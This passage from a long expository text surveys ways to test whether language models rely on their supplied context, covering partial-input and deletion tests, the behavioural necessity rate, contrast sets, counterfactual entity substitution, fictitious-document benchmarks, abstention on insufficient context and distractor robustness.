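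retention = (blind − chance) / (full − chance),

where "blind" is accuracy without the image and "full" is accuracy with it. For questions with k options, chance is 1/k, averaged over the questions if k varies. For free-form answers they set it to zero.

Suppose a model gets 70 per cent of four-option questions right with images and 40 per cent without them. It therefore keeps 40/70, or 57 per cent, of its accuracy when the images are removed. Guessing would get 25 per cent right, so the model keeps only (40 − 25)/(70 − 25) = 15/45, or 33 per cent, of its accuracy above chance.

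The correction can change how two benchmarks compare. Ye and colleagues tested the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on BLINK, a set of visual perception questions, and on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams. The simple ratios were almost the same, at 0.83 and 0.85, but the corrected ratios were 0.27 for BLINK and 0.66 for MathVerse.

The correction lowers the figures in *Mirage* but does not remove the problem. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 456 of the 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, without seeing an image. That is 43.8 per cent, compared with 61.5 per cent with images, so the simple ratio is 71 per cent. If each question has five options, the corrected ratio is 57 per cent.

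Subtracting 1/k corrects only for random guessing. Always choosing the longest option or always giving the most common answer may score higher than random guessing. When Sugawara and colleagues removed the questions from SQuAD 2.0, BERT replied "no answer" every time and still scored 50.1, because about half of the questions have no answer. A tester should therefore also report the score of the best strategy that ignores the content.

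Chance also affects attempts to clean a benchmark. Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the models under comparison answers correctly without the image. But if three models guessed independently at random on questions with five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent, of them. The method would discard about half of the benchmark even if every question required the image. With GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, it removed 77 per cent of MicroVQA. On the remaining 240 questions, GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4 per cent with the images, which is below chance, probably because the filter had kept many questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

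### Leaving out one step

Partial-input tests cannot show whether a model uses every fact that a multi-hop question is meant to require. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, studied this in HotpotQA, where each question comes with two paragraphs that a reader should need to answer it and eight distractors that should make no difference to the answer. One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a certain nature reserve was set up to protect. The first relevant paragraph says the reserve protects bonobos, and the second says people used to call the bonobo the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can find the answer there without knowing anything about the reserve.

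To see how often this works, Min and colleagues built a version of BERT that read each paragraph separately and gave the answer from the most promising one. It could not combine facts from two paragraphs, yet it scored 67.1 F1, close to the best published result at the time, 69.8. People could also often answer without one of the relevant paragraphs. On 200 questions with a bridge entity, graduate students scored 87.4 F1 with all ten paragraphs, and a different group scored 82.1 with the first relevant paragraph missing.

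The team then examined 100 of these questions by hand. Only 27 required both hops. In 35, as with the bonobo, the distractors were too weak to compete with the right answer. Another 26 contained more clues than a reader needed. One asks which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures. The company had only one founder, so the rest of the description is unnecessary. Eight were single-hop questions to begin with, and the last four had faulty answers.

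Stronger distractors helped less once the model was trained on them. When Min and colleagues chose distractors likely to mislead their single-paragraph model, its score fell from 67.1 to 46.8, but it recovered to 60.1 after they retrained it on examples with distractors of this kind.

A model that cannot combine facts shows that shortcuts exist, but not how much ordinary models depend on them. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, devised a test for any model that reports its confidence. "DiRe" is short for disconnected reasoning, which means handling the supporting facts separately without using one to find or interpret another. For a question with supporting facts f₁ and f₂ in context C, the test has three steps:

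1. Run the model on C without f₁, and record its answer and confidence.
2. Run it on C without f₂, and record the same.
3. Keep the answer with the higher confidence, and compare it with the correct one.

The model never sees both supporting facts at once, so it cannot have connected them in the context. If the answer it keeps is correct, it could have answered the original question by disconnected reasoning. With n supporting facts, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to split them into two groups, and the model fails the test if any split gives the right answer.

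XLNet, a language model from 2019, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, but disconnected reasoning could account for all but 17.5 points. A much simpler network had about as many points that disconnected reasoning could not account for, so most of the apparent progress between the two models may have come from better use of shortcuts. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that their test is unfair to a model that already knows the removed fact and properly connects it to the other fact.

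### The behavioural necessity rate

In September 2026, Tao and colleagues published a simpler measure for current models, the behavioural necessity rate. It starts from the questions that a model answers correctly with the full context, because a model cannot lose an answer it never had. For each such question i, the tester deletes the evidence for one hop h at a time. Let Dᵢₕ be 1 if the model still answers correctly after the deletion and 0 if it does not. The model needed that evidence if its answer went from right to wrong, so the necessity of the hop is 1 − Dᵢₕ. Averaging over the set Hᵢ of hops in the question gives

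nᵢ = (1/|Hᵢ|) Σₕ (1 − Dᵢₕ),

and averaging nᵢ over all the questions that the model first answered correctly gives the behavioural necessity rate.

One three-hop question, based on an example from Tao and colleagues, is "Which museum displays the manuscript that Evan Hale's son wrote?" With the full context, a model correctly answers Harbor Museum. The three deletions might then have the following results.

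| Deleted evidence | Model's answer | Dᵢₕ | 1 − Dᵢₕ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liam Hale is Evan Hale's son | Harbor Museum | 1 | 0 |
| Liam Hale wrote *Winter Letters* | Harbor Museum | 1 | 0 |
| Harbor Museum displays *Winter Letters* | "I don't know" | 0 | 1 |

The score for this question is (0 + 0 + 1)/3, or 33 per cent. The model needed only the last sentence, perhaps because the context mentions no other museum. If the test also included a two-hop question on which each deletion changed the answer, the combined score would be (1/3 + 1)/2, or 67 per cent. Counting all five deletions equally would give 3/5, or 60 per cent. Averaging within each question first prevents questions with longer chains from counting more.

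Tao and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on three standard benchmarks. The table gives averages over the three models, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, full context | Accuracy, background deleted | Accuracy, one hop deleted | Behavioural necessity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 | 27.4 |
| HotpotQA | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 | 16.6 |
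| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 | 17.0 |

The third column is a control. A model might lose an answer because a deletion disrupts the text, so the team also deleted a similar amount of text that was not supporting evidence. Accuracy hardly changed, so the losses in the fourth column came from the missing evidence. Still, the models kept their correct answers after roughly three quarters or more of the deletions. They lost more answers, 43.5 and 48.9 per cent, on two newer benchmarks that include false chains of facts to discourage shortcuts.

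The team also tried a test for long documents in which nobody has marked the evidence. It deleted a random stretch covering 20 per cent of the text, and did this three times. An answer that depended on a single place in the document would survive all three deletions about 51 per cent of the time (0.8³). On 100 questions from LongBench v2, a benchmark of long texts, between 75 and 82 per cent of the correct answers survived, depending on the model, so many of them did not depend on any single place.

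### Rebuilding questions so that every hop matters

After measuring these rates, Tao and colleagues rewrote 790 MuSiQue questions to block the bypasses. For each question, language models planned and wrote the changes in four stages:

1. Replace the people, works and places in the chain with invented ones, so that the model cannot recall the answer. The manuscript question originally concerned other names.
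2. Split some facts into two. For example, one sentence says that *Winter Letters* is entry E7 in an exhibition catalogue, and another says that the museum for entry E7 is Harbor Museum. Neither is enough alone.
3. Add complete chains that lead to wrong answers. Evan Hale also has a nephew, who wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is on display at West Museum. Looking for a manuscript in a museum now turns up two candidates, and only the word "son" in the question separates them.
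4. Insert the new sentences into the original passages, then check that they express the planned facts and do not create a second correct answer.

The team fixed the set of questions before running any deletion tests, so it could not select the ones that gave high rates. On the rebuilt questions, the average rate for the same three models rose from 27.4 to 94.4 per cent. Deleting background text left 90 to 93 per cent of correct answers intact, while deleting supporting evidence left only about 6 per cent.

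The new questions were also harder. Accuracy with the full context fell to between 68.5 and 83.5 per cent, depending on the model, and about two thirds of the wrong answers were the ends of the planted false chains. The rate could have risen just because the models got a different set of questions right, so the team recalculated the rate using only questions that a model had answered correctly in both versions. The increase was still 67 to 70 points.

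In a smaller experiment on 73 questions, renaming and splitting alone raised the average rate from 23.3 to 57.9 per cent, and adding the false chains raised it to 91.3 per cent. These results are consistent with the models having bypassed the original chains partly through memory and partly through surface cues.

The higher rate means that a correct answer to a rebuilt question is better evidence that the model had to use each hop. The models did not change, so the rate does not show that they became better at multi-hop reasoning. However, rebuilt questions contain invented people and planted sentences that make them less natural than the questions people ask, and a model may treat them differently.

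### Evidence in two languages

A model can depend on a document and still fail a direct question about it. Meng, Mohammed and Monz found this in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (January 2026), using two-hop questions whose documents were in English, French, Russian, Arabic or Chinese. One question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. An English document identifies the actress as Shirley Temple, and a French one says she became chief of protocol.

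Before translating the questions, the team discarded any that the models could answer with a document missing. It then asked Gemma-3-27B each two-hop question and a separate question about each hop. For questions in Chinese with documents in other languages, the model failed the first-hop question in 33 per cent of the cases where it answered the two-hop question correctly. In the example, it would give Temple's position correctly but fail to say who played Corliss Archer.

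To see whether the model had ignored the first document in such cases, Meng and colleagues removed parts of the input and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They added up the changes for each document and calculated its share of the total. In the English questions they examined, the first document accounted for at least a third of the total, and its share was usually larger when the model had failed the first-hop question than when it had answered everything correctly.

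Meng and colleagues conclude that the model was combining the two documents without working through the steps explicitly. Their result shows that the first document mattered, but it doesn't prove that the model used that document to identify Temple. The document might have helped in a cruder way, for instance by making names connected with film more likely. In the same cases, accuracy fell sharply when the team inserted other documents on similar topics, which would fit this explanation.

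### What a surviving answer can mean

If an answer survives a deletion, the model did not need the deleted text on that occasion. The reason could be any of the following, and only some of them are faults:

- Memory. Replacing the names with invented ones, as Tao and colleagues did, makes this much less likely.
- Duplicate evidence. A tester can search the remaining text for a second statement of the same fact and delete that too. Shapley values address the problem by averaging over many combinations of deletions.
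- A shortcut. The context may contain only one museum or one animal. Adding a plausible rival should then mislead the model.
- A legitimate inference. Suppose that the rebuilt passage says that Evan Hale's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, and someone deletes the sentence that calls Liam his son. If *Winter Letters* is the only other manuscript, a careful reader could still choose it by elimination.

With only two candidates left, the model could also guess right half the time, so a tester should repeat each deletion several times or use more candidates.

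Success on partial input also doesn't show how a model uses the full input. A student who can guess an exam answer from the options may still read the question when it is there. Trivedi and colleagues warn that a model may behave differently with part of a context than with all of it. Even when the images were always missing, GPT-5.1's accuracy depended on the wording of the prompt.

An experiment by Ye and colleagues shows how misleading the inference can be. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on geometry questions with every diagram replaced by a plain grey canvas, so this training could not reward the model for using diagrams. Its accuracy on new questions rose by 12.5 percentage points when they included real diagrams, but by only 1.4 points when they included grey canvases. Most of the improvement therefore depended on diagrams, even though the model had seen none during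 this training.

A model may therefore be able to answer a question with or without using the evidence. Removing the evidence shows whether the model can answer without it, but not whether the model uses it when it is available. To find that out, a tester has to keep the input complete and edit it so that using the evidence leads to a different answer than ignoring it.

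## Editing the evidence in ways that should, and should not, change the answer

Editing a complete input can test a model's sensitivity or its invariance. A counterfactual edit changes a piece of evidence so that the correct answer changes, and a model is sensitive to that evidence if its answer changes accordingly. Invariance is tested with edits that leave the correct answer the same, such as adding a distractor. A model is invariant to the added or changed material if its own answer stays the same.

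A model can have one property without the other. Suppose a tester changes "He was born in Germany" in the Strauss passage to "He was born in Austria", and separately adds "Machiavelli was born in Florence" to the end of the original passage. The table shows where three models would say the author of *Thoughts on Machiavelli* was born.

| How the model answers | Original passage | "Germany" changed to "Austria" | Machiavelli sentence added |
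|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the passage | Germany | Austria | Germany |
| Recalls the fact | Germany | Germany (wrong) | Germany |
| Gives the place after the last "born in" | Germany | Austria | Florence (wrong) |

The model that answers from memorized facts passes the invariance test because its answer doesn't depend on the passage. The edit in the sensitivity test changed the words "born in", so the model that relies on those words passes that test.

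Average accuracy can hide both failures. Suppose 100 questions each come with an original and an edited passage. One model gets every original question right from memory and every edited one wrong. Another gets both versions of 50 questions right and both versions of the other 50 wrong. Both models score 50 per cent on average, but the first never changed its answer to match an edited passage. Testers therefore count a pair as correct only if the model gets both versions right, which gives 0 per cent for the first model and 50 per cent for the second.

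Pair accuracy cannot be calculated from the two separate accuracies alone. If a model answers a share p of the original questions and a share q of the edited ones correctly, its pair accuracy can lie anywhere between p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of p and q. A model with 80 per cent accuracy on each version could therefore have a pair accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent.

### Contrast sets

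Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, extended pairs to larger groups. A contrast set for a test question x contains inputs x′ that are close to x (d(x, x′) < ε for some distance measure d) but usually have different correct answers. No formula captures which changes to a text are small but meaningful, so the team had experts choose them, in most cases the people who had built the dataset. A model's consistency is the share of sets in which it gets every item right, including the original.

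One of the team's ten datasets was DROP, whose questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic. The crowd workers who wrote the questions had left patterns in the dataset. For example, questions about the order of events typically followed the order of the passage, and 2 was the most common answer to "how many" questions. The experts added reasoning steps, reversed the meaning of words (changing "shortest" to "longest", for instance), and changed the order of events, sometimes by swapping their dates. MTMSN, a model built on BERT, scored 79.9 F1 on the original test and 54.2 on the edited questions, and it got every item right in only 39.0 per cent of the sets. It scored 47.3 when the edit reordered events and 67.5 when the edit added a step, which suggests that it had relied on the order of the passage.

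Editing took one to three minutes per item for most datasets, so a person could write about 1,000 items a week. The experts did not look at models' responses while writing, because doing so would have tailored the edits to one model's weaknesses.

Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a contrast set can show that a model fails to follow the evidence but cannot confirm that the model follows it, because nobody can write every possible edit. Consistency also falls as sets grow. A model that has an independent 90 per cent chance of getting each item right would be consistent on 81 per cent of pairs but only 59 per cent of sets of five, so consistency scores are comparable only between sets of similar size.

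### Replacing the answer with another name

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that automates one kind of counterfactual edit. The program finds questions whose answer is a name, date or number, and replaces that answer throughout the passage, usually with another of the same type. In one example, a passage about the First World War says that the United States declared war on Germany, and the program replaces "Germany" with "Taiwan". A model that answers from the edited passage should say that the United States fought Taiwan.

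To measure how often models fall back on memory, the team took only the questions that a model had answered correctly before the edit. If pₒ is the share for which the model still gives the original answer, and pₛ is the share for which it gives the substitute, the memorization ratio is

M = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ).

The team fine-tuned T5, a family of generative models, on Natural Questions, a large set of questions. The ratio rose with model size on questions that appeared in the training data or whose answers did, from under 15 per cent for the 60-million-parameter model to at least 50 per cent for the 11-billion-parameter model.

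The ratio depends on the training procedure as well as size. When Longpre and colleagues added edited passages to the training data, the ratio on training questions fell from 29.5 to 2.6 per cent. Exact match on unedited questions whose answers the model had not seen in training rose from 32.9 to 40.0 per cent. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports a ratio below 3.6 per cent on Natural Questions for FiD, a model that reads several passages at once, when it had trained with several passages and the search reliably found the answer.

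The ratio leaves out every answer that is neither the original nor the substitute. If a model gives the original answer to 30 questions, the substitute to 45 and something else to 25, the ratio is 30/(30 + 45), or 40 per cent. Longpre and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that can only copy spans from the passage. Its ratio was negligible, but it gave a third answer to at least 15 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly. The ratio may also be low only because the model never knew the original answer, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out.

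Recent models still have trouble with passages that contradict familiar facts. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) compared models' answers to 791 questions when given original and counterfactual passages. Gemma-4-31B answered 85.5 per cent correctly with the original passages and 42.1 per cent with the counterfactual ones. Qwen3.6-27B, with its thinking mode off, fell from 88.4 to 47.4 per cent. These scores don't show how many of the wrong answers came from memory.

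The probabilities a model assigns to competing answers can shift without changing its final answer. Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026), in *Search From the Start*, measured such shifts with log P(original) − log P(counterfactual), which is positive when the model assigns the real fact a higher probability than the false one. They had trained models of up to 3.3 billion parameters on text with search queries and results inserted. On 1,000 facts, such as Einstein's birth in 1879, evidence for a false value lowered this measure more in these models than in ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. Neither this measure nor the memorization ratio shows how a network resolves the conflict internally.

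### Replacing everything: MemoReason

If only one well-known fact in a passage is changed, it conflicts with the model's memory and sometimes with the rest of the passage. MemoReason, which Tighidet and colleagues released in September 2026, mostly avoids such conflicts by replacing all the people, places, dates and numbers at once. It starts from the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, with 12 questions on each. Each introduction has 10 fictitious versions, so there are 1,200 questions about the originals and 12,000 about the fictitious versions, which require the same reasoning.

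Careless replacement would make the documents incoherent. For each document, the team therefore recorded rules that every version must obey:

- Totals still add up, as with the fourteen casualties in the earlier example.
- A number that goes with a plural noun is at least 2.
- Dates and quantities keep their original order.
- Values stay within a plausible range, so that nobody lives to be 800.
- Linked attributes, such as the name of a country and the word for its inhabitants, change together.

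An optimisation program finds numbers that satisfy the rules. Claude Opus 4.6 invented the names, and the team checked that they did not exist on Wikipedia or elsewhere on the web. Claude also drafted the annotations and questions, which 15 people then reviewed. They corrected almost half of the question-answer pairs, and the whole process took about 200 hours.

The 12 questions cover four types (lookup, arithmetic, time and other inference), each with three kinds of answer. Variant answers change when the names and values change, so they test sensitivity. Invariant answers stay the same, such as "yes" to a question about whether one event preceded another. Refusal questions have no answer in any version of the document.

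The table shows accuracy on all questions, in per cent. It also shows the change in accuracy on reasoning questions (the three types other than lookup) from factual to fictitious documents, in percentage points.

| Model | Factual | Fictitious | Change, variant answers | Change, invariant answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7 | 92.3 | −7.8 | −1.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7 | 90.3 | −8.0 | +0.4 |
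| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8 | 88.8 | −6.6 | −1.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.8 | 87.7 | −7.0 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.1 | 86.3 | −6.5 | −4.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 87.3 | 85.9 | −6.5 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 78.3 | 76.9 | −6.6 | +1.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.9 | 75.6 | −8.1 | −3.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 69.3 | 66.4 | −7.8 | −6.0 |

All nine models did significantly worse on reasoning questions with variant answers. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct had the largest drop on any single type of question, 15.7 points on inference questions (95 per cent confidence interval 6.5 to 24.8). Over the whole benchmark, the drops were only 1.3 to 5.3 points, but a small drop can be a large proportional rise in errors for a strong model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate, for example, rose from 4.3 to 7.7 per cent. Only three models did significantly worse on reasoning questions with invariant answers. Refusals showed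 no consistent pattern.

Reasoning before answering did not close the performance gap between factual and fictitious questions. OLMo-3-7B-Think, which writes out a chain of thought, beat OLMo-3-7B-Instruct by 15.0 points on factual reasoning questions and by 12.6 points on fictitious ones.

### What causes the drop

The obvious explanation is that models recall some of the real answers. If they also did this with fictitious documents, their wrong answers should often match the real ones, but Tighidet and colleagues report a rate of only 1.0 to 3.2 per cent on reasoning questions. The invented names might have prevented recall, so the team also kept the real names and changed only numbers and dates. The rate was still 2.0 to 3.2 per cent for the four models they tested.

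These rates probably understate how often a failure repeats the real answer. In the test with real names, the team calculated the share of each question's failures that repeated the real answer, then averaged those shares over all questions, counting questions without failures as zero. If a model failed on five versions of one question, twice by giving the real answer, and made no mistakes on nine other questions, 40 per cent of its failures would repeat the real answer, but the reported rate would be 4 per cent. The main results seem to use the same method. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 41 fictitious lookups, so even one repeat would be 2.4 per cent of its failures, but its reported rate is 1.0 per cent.

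Even so, direct recall cannot explain most of the failures. The 300 reasoning questions with variant answers each have ten versions, making 3,000 in total. At Claude Sonnet 4.6's reported rate of 2.0 per cent, at most about 60 of its 325 failures could have repeated the real answer.

Familiar material may help in less direct ways, and the team tried to find out which material matters. On 400 questions with invariant answers, changing only the names lowered OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score by 3.8 points, and changing only the numbers and dates lowered Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score by 4.5 points. Neither change alone had a significant effect on OLMo-3-7B-Think. The team also counted how often the real names occurred in that model's training data, and found no clear relation between this frequency and the size of the drop.

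Invented names may also be harder to process, regardless of what the model remembers. A name like Velanthor, from one of the fictitious documents, is likely to break into several tokens that rarely occur together. A tester could check for this by giving the documents familiar names from unrelated fields, though that would bring back some conflicts with the model's memory. Such conflicts may have a small effect of their own. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91.9 per cent when the team replaced 80 per cent of the names and values, compared with 92.3 per cent when they were all replaced.

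Inconsistencies in the fictitious documents could also contribute to the drops, because they lower only the fictitious score. One audit found subtle problems in about 1.4 per cent of the questions, and the team corrected them before release. The drops therefore show that models do better with familiar material, but they do not measure how often models answer from memory.

### Counterfactual tables

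Some applications require a model to follow data that contradict its training data, such as when a company explores a hypothetical scenario or has records newer than the model. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, tested this with a football database. They changed facts such as countries' capitals, clubs' stadiums and players' citizenship, mostly by swapping existing values between rows. They changed linked fields together and kept the identifiers, so the tables stayed consistent with each other. The models answered 214 questions on each version, and a separate model, GPT-4o, judged both the answer and a short explanation.

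The table gives accuracy in per cent on the original and then the counterfactual database, for four of the ten models.

| Model | Lookup in one table | Lookup across tables | Reasoning across tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98.4 → 100.0 | 94.9 → 88.6 | 94.6 → 89.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100.0 → 100.0 | 94.9 → 84.8 | 77.0 → 58.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.4 → 96.7 | 89.9 → 69.6 | 66.2 → 55.4 |
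| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.5 → 68.9 | 78.5 → 35.4 | 40.5 → 31.1 |

The stronger models could copy a surprising value from a single cell, but they followed the data less reliably when they had to combine tables. For example, to name the capital of a player's country of citizenship, a model has to keep one counterfactual value in context while it looks up another.

Wang and Liu's figures only partly support their conclusion that the gap widens as the reasoning gets harder. Six of the ten models had their largest gap on lookups across tables, and only GPT-5.4-Mini had its largest gap on the hardest questions, which involve comparing records or working out which were valid at a given time. One reason may be that weaker models already got many of the hardest questions wrong on the original database, which left less room for a drop.

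The cause of the errors is also uncertain. Wang and Liu read the explanations for answers that had changed and found that many appealed to real-world facts. They plan to ask the questions without any tables to see what each model already knows, and to check systematically whether wrong answers match the original database.

### When the right response becomes "I don't know"

An edit can also remove the answer without supplying another, in which case the model should say that the context is insufficient. A deletion test makes the same kind of edit, but in this test the tester tells the model to use only the context and scores whether it declines to answer.

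For each question, Zhang and colleagues prepared a sufficient context c⁺ and an insufficient one c⁻ that lacks a key piece of information. Let y⁺ and y⁻ be the model's responses to the two contexts. Each response is correct, wrong or an abstention, meaning that the model declines to answer. The team measured

- over-answering: P(y⁻ is not an abstention)
- over-abstention: P(y⁺ is an abstention)
- strict pair accuracy: P(y⁺ is correct and y⁻ is an abstention).

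The 39 models tested, counting thinking and non-thinking modes separately, had 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The best strict pair accuracy, averaged over the four sets of questions, was 64.4 per cent, for Qwen3.5-9B in thinking mode. Most models tended to answer when the context was insufficient, but some tended to decline when it was sufficient. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct answered only 12.2 per cent of the questions with insufficient context, but also declined 48.4 per cent of those with sufficient context.

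A test with only one kind of context would give a misleading ranking. When the context was sufficient, Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking, answering 81.4 per cent of questions correctly compared with 78.5 per cent without it. But when the context was insufficient, it declined to answer only 43.4 per cent of the time with thinking, compared with 72.2 per cent without it. Its strict pair accuracy was 33.8 per cent with thinking and 55.2 per cent without.

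A training experiment by the same team shows that testing the two kinds of context on different questions can be even more misleading. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multi-hop questions with sufficient context and single-hop questions with insufficient context. The model could therefore earn its rewards by answering or declining according to which dataset a question came from, and apparently it did. A test with the same mismatch would have made the model look excellent, because it answered 81.8 per cent of multi-hop questions correctly with sufficient context and declined 98.6 per cent of single-hop questions without it. But its strict pair accuracy was only 27.4 per cent on the multi-hop set and 31.5 per cent on the single-hop set. After training on both contexts for every question, strict pair accuracy reached 61.0 and 75.3 per cent.

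A correct answer to a question with insufficient context suggests that the model used memory. Zhang and colleagues found such answers from every model, and within most model families, larger models gave more of them. As with deletion tests, other explanations are possible, especially for the multi-hop questions, where the team replaced only one annotated fact.

*EviScope* (Deswal, 2026) combines missing evidence with two other edits in a small test of 40 SQuAD questions. Each question has four contexts: the evidence alone, the evidence with unrelated passages, unrelated passages alone, and the evidence with a passage that contradicts it. A model should answer in the first two cases, decline in the third and report a conflict in the fourth. With a simple prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash responded correctly to all four contexts for 34 questions, Qwen2.5-7B for 20 and Llama 3.1 8B for 15.

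A second prompt told the models to decide first whether the evidence was sufficient, insufficient or conflicting. Qwen's score fell to 6 questions and Llama's to 4, while Gemini's rose to 35. Qwen began to report conflicts where evidence was missing. Llama ignored real conflicts more often, answering in 31 of the 40 conflicting cases instead of 11. With only 40 questions, each is worth 2.5 percentage points, so Gemini's one-question gain means little.

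### Adding material that should not matter

Tests of invariance often add a sentence that looks relevant. Jia and Liang, in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), added sentences to SQuAD passages and cut the average F1 of sixteen models from 75 to 36 per cent. Each added sentence resembles the question but doesn't contradict the correct answer, according to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). For the Strauss question, the added sentence might be "The author of *Thoughts on Descartes* was born in Portugal". A person notices that this is a different book, but a model that matches words may answer Portugal. All sixteen models predate BERT, so the size of the drop is mainly of historical interest.

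GSM-NoOp, a set of arithmetic problems from 2024, applies the same idea to numbers by adding a clause that doesn't affect the calculation. If a problem asks how many apples someone picked and mentions that five of them were small, the total doesn't change, but a model that uses every number may subtract the five.

An edit can test invariance without adding anything. Longpre and colleagues replaced some answers with other names for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", and accepted either name. T5 still gave neither name at least 15 per cent of the time, though some of its answers were other wordings of the right one that exact-match scoring rejected. This test is a useful control for counterfactual edits because it shows how often a replacement disrupts a model's answers even when it creates no conflict.

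Distractors do more harm when they are related to the question. *UNREAL* (October 2026), which presents a single model for searching and reading, compares distractors returned by a search with the same number of random passages. The passage with the answer was always present, but the retrieved distractors lowered scores more, and the difference grew with the number of passages. The false chains that Tao and colleagues planted in multi-hop questions exploit the same weakness. Unrelated passages like those in EviScope are therefore a mild test, and a system that passes it may still fail when a real search engine returns related passages that don't contain the answer.

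### Position and wording in long contexts

The answer to a question about a long document should not depend on where the evidence is or whether it repeats the words of the question. Testers usually check this by planting a sentence, called a needle, in a long unrelated text. If the question and the needle share unusual words, a model can find the needle by matching those words.

The NoLiMa benchmark, short for "no literal matching", removes this shortcut. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" To connect the two, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. The study placed each needle at 26 positions in texts of more than 60,000 tokens, which it assembled from book extracts.

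An average over positions can hide a consistent failure. A model that always missed the needle at one of the 26 positions and found it at the others would score 96 per cent. A tester should therefore report accuracy at each position, along with the share of needles that the model finds at every position.

A wrong answer about Yuki doesn't prove that the model failed to find the sentence, since the model may not know where the Semper Opera House is. Asking the same question with only the needle as context would show whether it does. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa so that models must also cite the needle, in texts of 10,000 to 1 million characters. Some versions add a second needle that either agrees with or contradicts general knowledge. It might place the opera house in Lisbon, for instance. The right answer then depends on a fact that the model cannot supply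 from memory. The citations help to show which needles the model found, though it can cite the right needle without having used it.

A longer input may hurt a model's performance even when the model finds the evidence, as the title of *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) indicates. A fair comparison of two positions or two distractors should therefore keep the total length the same. Otherwise, the extra text may cause a drop that seems to come from a misleading passage.

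Instructions can also change what counts as a correct response. The standard prompt in *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) tells models to give the most logical answer they can clearly infer when a story does not state one. MemoReason's prompt tells them to use only the document and to say "Cannot be determined" if the document does not settle the question. The question about Dresden needs outside knowledge, so a model following MemoReason's prompt literally could reasonably decline to answer it.

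### Separating bad edits from bad reading

A flawed edit can make a model seem to have misread the passage. Longpre and colleagues replaced the answers in passages with others of the same type from the dataset, and asked people to mark the answers in the original and edited versions. People marked the expected answer in 91 per cent of the original passages and 82 per cent of the edited ones. A model that reads as well as a person would therefore score about nine percentage points lower on the edited passages.

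Some of the edited passages make little sense. In one, "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", because the program had replaced "The Crazy Chicken" with another answer. It may be reasonable for a model not to repeat this. When the team deliberately replaced numbers or dates with names, T5 kept the original answer at least 83 per cent of the time on questions like those in its training data. That result is weak evidence of how well T5 follows a plausible passage.

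Before testing a model, someone should check each edit for the following:

- The edited context supports the intended answer and no other, and the old answer is gone from every place where it would still count.
- The new answer is of the same type as the old one, and the text is grammatical and consistent.
- Nothing gives the edit away. Deswal, for example, banned wording that signals a conflict.
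- A person who did not write the edit, and who sees only the context and the question, gives the intended answer.

Gardner and colleagues applied the last check to Quoref, a dataset about pronouns and other references. A model based on XLNet scored 70.5 F1 on the original test and 55.4 on the contrast sets, a drop of about 15 points. On a sample of the same data, the scores of team members who had not written the edits fell from 95.2 to 88.4. The edits therefore seem to have made the questions somewhat harder or less clear, though probably not enough to explain the model's whole drop.

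Testers should also report how many edits they discarded. Zhang and colleagues had a language model remove key information from 1,000 single-hop contexts and 1,000 pairs of original and counterfactual contexts. Two postgraduate students checked the edits and kept 762 from the first set and 791 from the second. Without this check, testers might have penalised models on up to a quarter of the items for answering questions that could still be answered from the context.

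Suppose that a tester writes 200 pairs and reviewers reject 30 because the edited version is unclear. A model answers 150 of the remaining 170 original questions correctly. On the edited versions of those 150, it gives the new answer 120 times (80 per cent), the old answer 10 times (7 per cent) and something else 20 times (13 per cent). A useful report would give all of these figures, along with the edit failure rate of 30/200, or 15 per cent, which describes the test rather than the model. It would also include the 20 original questions that the model got wrong, because they show a lack of ability even without an edit.

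## Scoring how much each part of the input influenced the answer

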